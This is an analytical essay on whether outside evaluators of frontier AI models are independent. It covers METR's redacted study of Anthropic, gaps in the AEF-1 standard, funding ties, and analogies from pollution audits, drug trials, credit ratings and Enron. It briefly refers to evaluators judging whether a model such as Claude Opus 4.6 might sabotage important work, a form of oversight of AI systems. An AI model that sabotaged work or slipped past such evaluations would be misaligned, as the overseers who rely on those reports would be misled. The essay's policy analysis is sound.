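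The redactions affect some findings more than others. METR published its 1.9 estimate of recent speed with a confidence interval and showed how unreleased models contributed to it. Its finding that no significant bottleneck seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months is much harder to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR was also not confident in that finding, since its view had changed several times as it received more information. Both are reasons to give the finding less weight than the speed estimate.

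There are good signs that METR was free to disagree with Anthropic. In its companion review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

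KSL reports that when the study appeared, Anthropic was planning to go public later that month. An outside report that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before may frighten regulators, but it may also attract investors, which complicates the usual argument that a company would never want such a finding published. Publishing the doubling is therefore weaker evidence of METR's independence than its criticism of the risk report, which had no such obvious appeal. The timing does not show that METR softened anything, and METR takes no payment from Anthropic.

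### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

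This is a serious argument, because if Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing it could speed up every rival, including those with weaker safeguards. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell how many it would have made for safety alone.

The roadmap argument is also a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from someone who will keep it secret. In late November the business committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused on 4 December, giving the same reasons and again accepting that others would find METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day, recognising the case for not publishing the material but asking to see it in confidence by 11 December.

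A parliamentary committee might leak, and its members may lack the expertise to interpret training data. A second technical evaluator would avoid most of these problems. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, already works with Anthropic on model safety. If its researchers read the full report and publicly agreed that the evidence supports METR's conclusions, the public would no longer have to rely on METR's judgement alone, and Anthropic's methods would remain confidential.

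### What a party free to walk away would accept

To apply the arm's-length test, suppose that a consulting firm with many other clients and no ties to Anthropic or OpenAI received these terms.

It would have little trouble with redactions to protect trade secrets, since consultants routinely sign confidentiality agreements. It would probably accept a list of approved contacts, perhaps for a higher fee if the list slowed the work. It might even like the attestation rule, which would reduce the danger of publishing an employee's mistake. It would also accept a right to redact any non-public information, and even a complete veto over publication, because companies often commission reports that nobody outside reads and still pay the consultant.

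Nearly everything therefore passes the test, including the veto that Anthropic gave up in October. The test works for judging a price because the buyer and the seller each have a reason to resist a bad one. A company that buys private advice also suffers if restrictions make the advice worse. But if a published safety report omits a danger, much of the harm may fall on people who had no part in negotiating the contract.

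Knowing that an evaluator was free to refuse also does little to help a reader decide how far to believe its report. METR does not need Anthropic's money and could have rejected the redaction terms, but the public would then have had no outside estimate. METR's acceptance suggests that it considered a heavily redacted report better than none, and this may well be right.

A more useful test is which terms an informed reader would insist on before relying on the findings, much as the SEC asks what a reasonable investor would conclude about an auditor. Such a reader could accept redactions if the evaluator disclosed what kind of evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it, as METR did in November, and could accept attestation if the evaluator reported every refusal. A list of approved contacts would be harder to accept without a private channel for other employees, because the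 reader could not know what those employees would have said. A veto would be unacceptable unless the evaluator had announced the review beforehand.

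## The AEF-1 standard and the donors behind evaluators

Evaluators have also tried to set their own minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, publishes AEF-1, a standard setting out the conditions an outside evaluation must meet to count as independent. Transluce's invitation to the group's public launch in San Diego, *AI Evaluator Forum*, advertised the release of a new standard for independent evaluations. METR (2025) lists AEF-1 among the projects its staff contributed to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the Forum as an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce.

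The people who follow AEF-1 helped to write it, much as accountants write their own code of ethics. They know better than most how developers pressure evaluators, but they may be slower to see a problem in ties that many of them share, such as a past job at a developer or a grant from one of its shareholders. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in two essays from November and December 2026 that AEF-1 misses such ties.

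### What AEF-1 requires

METR describes AEF-1 as a standard on independence, access and transparency. Its main conditions on independence are statements about a completed evaluation, and a checklist adds more specific questions. METR published its answers with its Frontier Risk Report. The evaluator answers the checklist itself, so readers have to trust that the answers are true.

Section 2.2 covers control: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the developer. Promptfoo could not truthfully say this about a test of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI owns Promptfoo. Accenture could say it about a test of Anthropic's models, because Anthropic is its business partner, not its owner. A laboratory that earned 90% of its income from one developer would be a harder case, because the sentence sets no percentage of income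 that counts as "financial control".

Section 2.4 sets the condition for conflicts of interest: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." The third question covers shareholdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator. The fifth is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Answering "yes" does not disqualify the evaluator as long as it discloses the conflict. AEF-1 forbids control by the developer but allows many lesser ties if the evaluator discloses them.

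In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 others signed an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum set out its conditions for access and publication. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. The Forum wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff, and to be able to speak directly to the company's board. It also wants the company to protect evaluators from retaliation, and their funding to be secure even if they publish something unflattering.

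The letter would let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. The company could redact material only temporarily and only to protect certain interests, including intellectual property and public safety. These exceptions are broad, and Anthropic could cite both of these interests to defend its heavy redactions of METR's November study. An evaluation could therefore meet the letter's condition on redactions even if outsiders couldn't check its main conclusions.

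### METR's test for conflicts among its staff

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's own test from its conflict-of-interest policy. METR lists every potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, along with what each person contributed. It then considers whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

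Suppose a METR engineer's brother works at Anthropic. Few readers would care if the engineer only maintained the testing software, but many would if the engineer decided whether Anthropic's monitoring was good enough. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can, for example by giving that decision to someone else, and to disclose any that remain.

This test is close to the SEC's reasonable-investor test for auditors. It covers more than a list of questions would, because it applies to any conflict that would trouble a reader, even one nobody anticipated. However, METR applies the test to itself. Colleagues who know the engineer to be scrupulous will probably underestimate how much the brother's job would trouble a stranger. No regulator can overrule METR if it makes this mistake, as the SEC can with an audit firm.

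The passage also covers only the staff who worked on an assessment. A conflict affecting the whole organisation, such as a large donor's shares in the company under review, could have the same effect on a reader's trust even if none of those staff had a conflict of their own.

### Gaps in the conflict questions

Bak-Coleman begins his criticism of AEF-1 with a hypothetical example about a family. A brother and sister start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator with a grant from their father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that he would lose future invitations if his report were critical. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would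 reveal any of these conflicts.

The general condition in section 2.4 should cover most of these ties, because they are potential conflicts plainly relevant to the evaluation. An honest and careful evaluator would disclose them, but a busy evaluator, or one who would rather not think about the matter, could answer every question truthfully and leave them out. The lack of questions about these ties is therefore a weakness in AEF-1, though the standard does not permit evaluators to hide them.

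AEF-1's employment question covers only jobs held at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman gives two examples of what this misses. A contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies in the report, and the AEF-1 checklist did not show this. A co-author of Transluce's report on mental health had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, one of the models Transluce evaluated.

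Scientific journals require authors to disclose older interests. Bak-Coleman quotes the journal PNAS, which treats an interest as relevant if it existed in the 48 months before submission. He also cites the medical journal JAMA and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose standard disclosure form covers the previous 36 months. Under rules like these, both people would probably have had to declare their work for OpenAI.

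Journals generally publish the work of authors who declare such interests, so the comparison supports a longer look-back period but not a ban. The auditors' rule keeps former employees out of audits of the periods when they worked for the client. Under that rule, the METR contributor could have worked on a report about OpenAI's conduct after the contributor left. The Transluce co-author would have had more difficulty taking part because they had helped document the model under review.

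A job offer can influence an evaluator more than an old job because the evaluator can still lose it. One member of METR's team was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the November study. METR disclosed the talks and correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A reader who looked only at that answer would have missed the conflict. The Forum could fix this by extending the question to cover recent jobs and consulting, and any talks about future work.

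Bak-Coleman points out that section 2.2 covers control of an evaluator by the developer but not by the developer's competitors, whose stakes the evaluator only has to disclose. Disclosure may be enough for a small investment, such as Anthropic's in Goodfire. It is not enough for control, because an evaluator controlled by a competitor is no more independent than one controlled by the developer. Adding competitors to section 2.2 would fix this.

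**Family and colleagues.** In Bak-Coleman's story, the specific questions cover neither the sister's shares nor the father's investment. The SEC's rule on transactions with insiders does cover parents, siblings and in-laws, and AEF-1 could adopt such a list. A rule on friends and former colleagues would be much harder to write, because the field is small and many of its experts have worked for the companies they now study. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Requiring evaluators to list every acquaintance would produce long disclosures that nobody would read. METR's test works better here because it takes account of what each person did in the evaluation.

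Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and this is the objection the Forum can do least about. Section 2.2 does not help, because a developer does not "control" an evaluator merely by being free to choose another one next time. Disclosure hardly helps either, since nearly every evaluator of unreleased models would have to make the same statement. Reuters reports that experts are concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. The Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation, but a company can invite another evaluator without giving a reason. A standard that binds only evaluators cannot solve this. Developers would have to promise access for several years or let another body choose the evaluator.

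The father in the story invests in the company and pays for its evaluator through his charity. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 does not apply to the father because he is not the developer, and the checklist has no specific question about donors like him. The evaluator still has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, but it could sincerely believe that a donor's private investments were irrelevant to its work, or it might not know about them.

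People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to AEF-1, and he wrote the second after reading it. The Forum had already acknowledged in its September letter that its conditions were not comprehensive and that much more work was necessary. Most of the gaps in the questions would be easy to fix with a few more lines in a checklist. The gaps on future access and donors are harder to fix because they concern how the field gets its models and money.

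### Who pays for outside evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that carried them out, and then to those organisations' funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

The same outside evaluators appear in the system cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Most of the evaluators' other funding comes from the same small set of foundations, companies and governments. The study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if evaluators found their funders at random.

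One innocent explanation for the concentration is that few foundations want to pay for this work. It is still a problem, because evaluators with the same funder are not fully separate sources of evidence. If a large foundation lost interest in biological weapons, several groups might stop testing for them at about the same time. Readers would then see less evidence of danger from all of them, although the models had not become safer.

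The study is presented as preliminary and can include only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. Open organisations may therefore look more entangled than secretive ones, whose undisclosed donors give critics no connections to draw.

METR, one of the more open evaluators, names about 20 funders, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It also thanks Britain's AI Security Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought it donations.

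The list does not show how much each donor gave, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether any donor supplied a large share. By analogy with the 15% limit for auditors, a donor would deserve special attention if it had promised more than about $10.7m of METR's recent $71m in commitments. METR could lose its largest donor with little effect if that donor supplied 5% of the money, but if it supplied 50%, METR would depend heavily on it despite the length of the list.

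The AI Security Institute's place on the list also makes it less suitable for checking METR's unredacted report on Anthropic, because a funder may be reluctant to announce that an organisation it supports has made a serious mistake. The institute's confirmation would still be useful, since it is a government body with no shares in Anthropic, but an expert with no ties to METR would be a better choice.

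### Jaan Tallinn, Anthropic and SaferAI

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124m in May 2021. He has also funded SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how well AI developers, including Anthropic, manage risk.

Most of the rules in this area probably would not cover the tie. Anthropic does not control SaferAI through Tallinn's grants, so section 2.2 of AEF-1 is satisfied. An accountant would not treat the two as related parties merely because a minority investor in one donates to the other. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bans shareholdings, but as worded the ban applies to the evaluator and not to its funders.

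SaferAI's July 2025 ratings are a rough check on whether the tie mattered. Anthropic scored highest (35%), followed by OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak".

Anthropic, which has an investor connected to the rater, came first, but it led OpenAI by only two points and was still rated "weak". An unbiased rater might also have put Anthropic first. The ranking is therefore compatible with a small bias in its favour, no bias, or even a bias against it if it deserved a much larger lead.

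Ratings from organisations with no link to Tallinn could help to separate these possibilities. If several such organisations scored the same companies on the same criteria and put Anthropic ten points behind OpenAI, SaferAI's two-point lead for Anthropic would look suspicious. If they also put Anthropic slightly ahead, SaferAI's result would need little further explanation. The comparison should use the gap between companies, because some raters are harsher on every company.

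The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also from July 2025, gave Anthropic the highest grade too. However, Tallinn co-founded that institute, so the index's agreement with SaferAI is weaker support than agreement between two unconnected ratings would be.

Tallinn's investment could affect a rating through his grants only if people at SaferAI believed that he wanted Anthropic to do well and that a low score might cost them money. Grant records cannot show what they believed. They might reasonably have believed the opposite, because Tallinn has warned for years that advanced AI could cause human extinction. With that concern, he may prefer a severe report to a flattering one, even though his investment gives him a financial reason to want good news about Anthropic.

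METR has a similar but less direct link. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR thanks for its recommendations. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. He co-founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, Wendy. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but this policy does not exclude donors who own, or once owned, part of an AI company.

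### Whether shared donors undermine independence

Bak-Coleman's argument concerns the whole field more than any one grant. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another Forum member, Guidelight, used to work for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman suggests that if the companies were BP and Shell, few people would call the evaluators independent just because the oil money reached them through a charity.

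The comparison is persuasive about how such ties look. Most people would want to know about them, and research on the drug industry gives them reason to care who pays for a study. The comparison is less useful for predicting the direction of any bias. An oil company's charity would presumably want the company to keep selling oil, whereas several of the donors behind AI evaluators also support campaigns to restrain AI developers. Bak-Coleman himself complains about "crank claims" that AI will destroy humanity. If donors have encouraged evaluators to take such claims too seriously, their reports may exaggerate the danger of Anthropic's models, which would be unlikely to help its shareholders.

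Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Giving shares away stops the donor from profiting personally, but it may leave evaluators more exposed to the developer's share price. For example, a charity with $1bn, half of it in one AI developer's shares, would make grants of $50m a year if it gave away 5% of its assets annually. If the share price halved, the charity would have $750m left and its grants would fall to $37.5m. An evaluator that relied on those grants could lose funding because of its own damaging report on the developer, even though no billionaire would lose money. Selling the shares and investing the money elsewhere would solve this, and Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 should make that easier for early investors and the charities they have given shares to.

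Diversified funding is a better answer, because an evaluator with many donors can risk annoying one of them, provided the same report would not annoy the others. If ten donors each supply a tenth of its income and four hold shares in the same developer, 40% of its income comes from donors who could lose money from the same bad news about that developer. METR's donor list includes large general-purpose foundations and a government body as well as donors from the technology world, so its funding is probably more diverse than this, but this can't be confirmed without the missing amounts.

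METR's defenders can also point to its published criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do the research entirely by itself. In November, METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

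These reports show that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic. They count strongly against the simplest version of the worry, which is that donors with shares in Anthropic expect METR to treat the company kindly, and that it does. They are weaker evidence about topics on which METR has published nothing. An evaluator could be honest about every question it investigated and still neglect one that its donors found uninteresting.

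Donors probably have their largest effect on which evaluators exist and what they study. A foundation that worries about people losing control of AI systems is likely to support METR, while one that worries more about fraud or discrimination is likely to support a different evaluator. Nobody at METR has to change a conclusion to keep a donor happy, because the donors chose METR for the work it already wanted to do. Readers can accept METR's findings about loss of control, but donors' interests partly explain why so much of the available evidence concerns that danger.

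The last reply is that evaluators have few other sources of funding. Taking money from developers would create a more direct conflict of interest, and ordinary charities may not understand the work. A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press argued for creating trusted inspection bodies before the first AI disaster, modeled on Germany's TÜV associations, which began by inspecting steam boilers. Until such bodies exist, the obvious donors are wealthy people who follow AI closely, and many of them have also invested in it.

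This is a good reason for a small evaluator to accept a grant from an AI investor, but a conflict of interest can bias a report even if it was unavoidable. The reason is also weaker for METR than for most evaluators. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard. An organisation that is shorter of people than of money can afford to turn down a donor with a large stake in a company it reviews.

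METR could also keep such donors and give readers the facts to judge the conflict. It could publish the size of its largest donations and ask those donors whether they hold more than, say, $1m of shares in any developer it evaluates. An evaluator that found that 30% of its income came from Anthropic's shareholders could then say so at the top of its next report on Anthropic. Readers would still have to decide whether the money had influenced the report. The evidence in the report, and a second evaluator with different donors, would help them more with that than a diagram of who funds whom.

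## Evidence from industries where the audited party chooses and pays

AI evaluation is too new, and too few organisations do it, to show how much a developer's money or goodwill changes what evaluators report. Other industries have let companies choose and pay their own reviewers for decades, and researchers have measured the effect. The strongest evidence comes from factories in western India, where economists changed the terms on which pollution auditors worked and then compared the auditors' readings with new measurements.

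### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial Indian state, ordered yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid a certified audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

As safeguards, the scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about $800. Auditors and plants said that a plant could get a report for as little as $200.

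Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
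- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got $700 per audit and the most accurate half got $1,050.

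Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took measurements at plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. Readings in that band are legal without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

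The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the legal limit at plants in the reform than at other plants. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

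The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant in the reformed group got all four, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The pay for accuracy may have contributed, since it started a year after the other changes and reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just as it began. But something else could have changed at the same time.

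Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts need one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still picks one, a lenient auditor will still win customers. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor may still invent the numbers. An AI developer that paid into a common fund but went on choosing its own evaluators could not cite Gujarat as evidence that this works. (A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the fund choose them as well.)

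The old system would have passed several of the accountants' tests. Plants and auditors were generally unrelated businesses that agreed their prices in a competitive market. An audit team with a full load of 15 similar plants got less than 7% of its income from each, well under the 15% threshold for fee dependence. But nearly every plant wanted a lenient report, so auditors risked losing customers in general if they were strict and could expect to gain them if they were lenient. The market price reflected this problem, since $480 was the going rate for a report whose measurements the auditor might not have taken. Under an arm's-length rule, that price would have been acceptable and the reformers' $900 would have been questionable.

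AI developers choose their evaluators much as the Gujarat plants chose their auditors, and the evaluators also hope for more work. But the Gujarat reform depended on re-measurement. A second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology, typically ten days later. Some AI evaluations can be repeated in nearly the same way. A second evaluator can put the same questions to the same version of a model if the developer keeps that version available and the first evaluator has recorded the settings, though neither is certain. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, and have swapped in weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. Other findings are judgements, with no measurement to repeat. If someone doubts METR's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to sabotage anything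 important, a second team can only weigh the evidence again.

Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms to draw from at random, and a plant that refused an audit risked closure. Few organisations can test a frontier model for a tendency to sabotage, and they would still depend on the developer for access even if they were paid from a pool.

### Drug and device studies

Drug and medical device companies pay for much of the research on whether their products work, and carry out some of it themselves. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from the international medical evidence network Cochrane, brought together 75 papers that compared these studies with studies that had other sponsors.

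In a Cochrane review, industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate in quality for the first ratio and low for the second. The review had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsored studies differed from others.

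On the standard measures of quality, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments, following them up and reporting all the planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

These measures cover how well researchers carried out the study they had designed, but not why the company wanted that question answered or why it chose that rival product for comparison. Even a trial carried out without error can make a new drug look better than it is if the comparison group takes too low a dose of the old one. Reviewers also can't apply the measures to a study that was never published. A Medical Xpress (2017) report on the review lists the framing of questions, the design and the selective reporting of favourable results among the ways sponsors can influence an outcome. Lisa Bero, one of the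 reviewers, said in the report that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

Some of the gap could have causes other than bias. Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random, but nobody assigned sponsors to studies that way. Companies may prefer to pay for large trials of products that already look promising, and those products would do better even in an honest trial. The review also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83). The explanation is less convincing here, because a drug's promise can account for good results but not for inaccurate descriptions of them.

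AI developers have the same opportunities to influence a study without making its methods less rigorous. OpenAI set the scope of METR's gpt-oss review before METR began, so even flawless work by METR would have been limited to that scope. The choice of comparison group can also affect the result. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model helps novices plan a biological attack. If the comparison group can use last year's model, the new one may appear to add very little, even if both groups are far more dangerous than people with only a search engine. Blinding the graders and enlarging the sample would not correct this. Readers would need to know who chose the comparison and whether the evaluator could have chosen another.

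Independent researchers can retest a drug years later because the molecule is still the same. By then, doctors have also treated many patients with it, so there has been time to discover a false claim. A developer may replace an AI model within months and withdraw the old one, so a later test is often of a different product. The ratio of 1.27 does not indicate how large any bias in AI evaluation is, because it comes from different kinds of products, sponsors and regulators.

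### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies whose bonds they rated. The two largest American agencies switched at different times, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so the two can be compared.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares ratings of corporate bonds that both Moody's and S&P rated between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in companies'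 finances cannot explain it, because that would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switch and reports that issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid ones. A company may share more information with an agency once it has hired that agency, and some of that information could justify a higher rating. Both studies may be right, since an agency can become more accurate on average while rating its best customers too generously. Private information does not obviously explain why S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, though the biggest issuers may also have had the most information to share.

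This is the best argument for letting the audited party pay, but it is weaker for AI. METR has roughly the same access as an Anthropic employee and doesn't charge Anthropic, so a developer can share private information with an evaluator without paying it.

An issuer that chooses its agency can also mislead investors even if no agency is biased, by asking several for a rating and publishing only the most favourable. This practice is known as rating shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, quote a former head of Moody's, Tom McGuire, who said that banks paid only if they got the rating they wanted and could otherwise try a competitor. In their model, every agency makes an honest, unbiased estimate, but the published ratings are still too high on average because investors never see the low ones. The bias grows with the number of ratings the issuer collects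 and how much they differ. Issuers of simple bonds gain little from shopping because agencies mostly agree about them, but agencies disagree more about complicated securities. Skreta and Veldkamp also conclude that competition between more agencies makes the bias worse.

The complicated securities that mattered most were those behind the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Banks pooled mortgages and other debts, then sold claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The safest tranches, which were the last to suffer losses, received the top rating, AAA. A bank that disliked an agency's rating could pay a small fee to keep it secret. If banks were shopping for favorable ratings, a tranche with only one rating should be suspect, because other agencies may have rated it lower. He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found that among mortgage tranches rated below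 AAA, those with one rating lost more than those with several.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied 2,790 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of debt. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. The agencies often made very different private assumptions about the same security but nearly always gave it the same rating. When Moody's model allowed a bank to label 10% more of a security AAA than S&P's did, S&P typically rated about 7% more of it AAA than its own model supported. Moody's made smaller adjustments in the other direction.

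Securities with larger adjustments were later downgraded more, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect good judgement about things the models left out. Griffin and colleagues call this catering, where an agency bends its own standards to avoid losing the customer to a more lenient rival. They cite the testimony of Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, who said he had been able to refuse just one especially questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted.

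The European Union has since required issuers of structured finance securities to obtain and publish at least two ratings. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, examined 12,469 European tranches from 1998 to 2018. After the reforms, investors no longer demanded extra interest when agencies' ratings agreed suspiciously closely, which suggests that they had stopped worrying about catering, where agencies inflate ratings to please issuers. Signs of rating shopping remained, and an issuer can still collect three ratings and publish only two. The financial crisis had also made investors warier, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

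An AI developer could shop in the same way, by asking four organisations to test a safeguard and describing only the two mildest reports in its system card. AI evaluators disagree a great deal, and in Skreta and Veldkamp's model such disagreement is what makes shopping worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators use different threat models and scoring rules, and that what counts as a pass is often unstated. Such disagreement also makes shopping harder to detect, because AI evaluators have no common scale like the one used for credit ratings. Requiring developers to publish every evaluation they commission would address this better than requiring them to publish two.

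Catering would require a different remedy. If two evaluators compete for the same developer's contracts, and the developer tells each what the other is about to conclude, their agreement is weak confirmation of their findings. It would be stronger if each evaluator submitted its findings to a third party before learning the other's.

Borrowers either repay or default, so researchers could eventually compare thousands of credit ratings with what happened, although this came too late for the investors who had bought the securities. Some AI evaluations will be tested in a similar way, for instance when criminals try to break a safeguard that an evaluator judged strong. A finding that a catastrophe is very unlikely will hardly ever be tested this way. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and a more lenient one at 1 in a million. Years without a catastrophe would fit both estimates,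 so nobody could tell from experience which evaluator had been too generous.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and exaggerated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. According to figures that Brundage and colleagues cite, Enron paid Andersen about $25m for auditing and $27m for consulting. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen saw signs of the fraud and ignored them rather than upset a valuable client.

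Doing so much business together did not by itself make Enron and Andersen related parties. The scandal was not about overcharging, and normal fees for both the audit and the consulting work would not have made investors any safer.

A cap on fee dependence would not have applied to Enron, whose $52m in fees was 15% of about $350m, while Andersen took in billions. The firm could afford to lose Enron, but the standing of the people on the account could rest largely on keeping that one client happy. The consulting did further damage because it meant Andersen was auditing arrangements it had helped to design.

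The Enron case is strong evidence against relying on an evaluator's reputation alone. Andersen had as much to lose as any auditor could, and within a year of the bankruptcy it had stopped auditing public companies. Its partners may still have judged that offending Enron would hurt them immediately, whereas a scandal might never come. But one scandal, remembered because it was extreme, cannot show how often consulting fees corrupt an audit. Many firms sold both auditing and consulting to the same client without any such disaster.

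The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to oversee auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the SEC also supported requiring companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress did not adopt this, and it let companies continue to choose and pay their auditors. The board's inspectors have since complained repeatedly about auditors who work through checklists and risk missing larger problems.

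Accenture, like Andersen, does other business with the company it is to review, though nothing suggests Accenture has done anything wrong. Andersen's failure means that Accenture's size and reputation are not enough to resolve the concern about its ties to Anthropic. Smaller evaluators can face Andersen's other problem if they advise a developer on how to build a safeguard and later report on whether it works.

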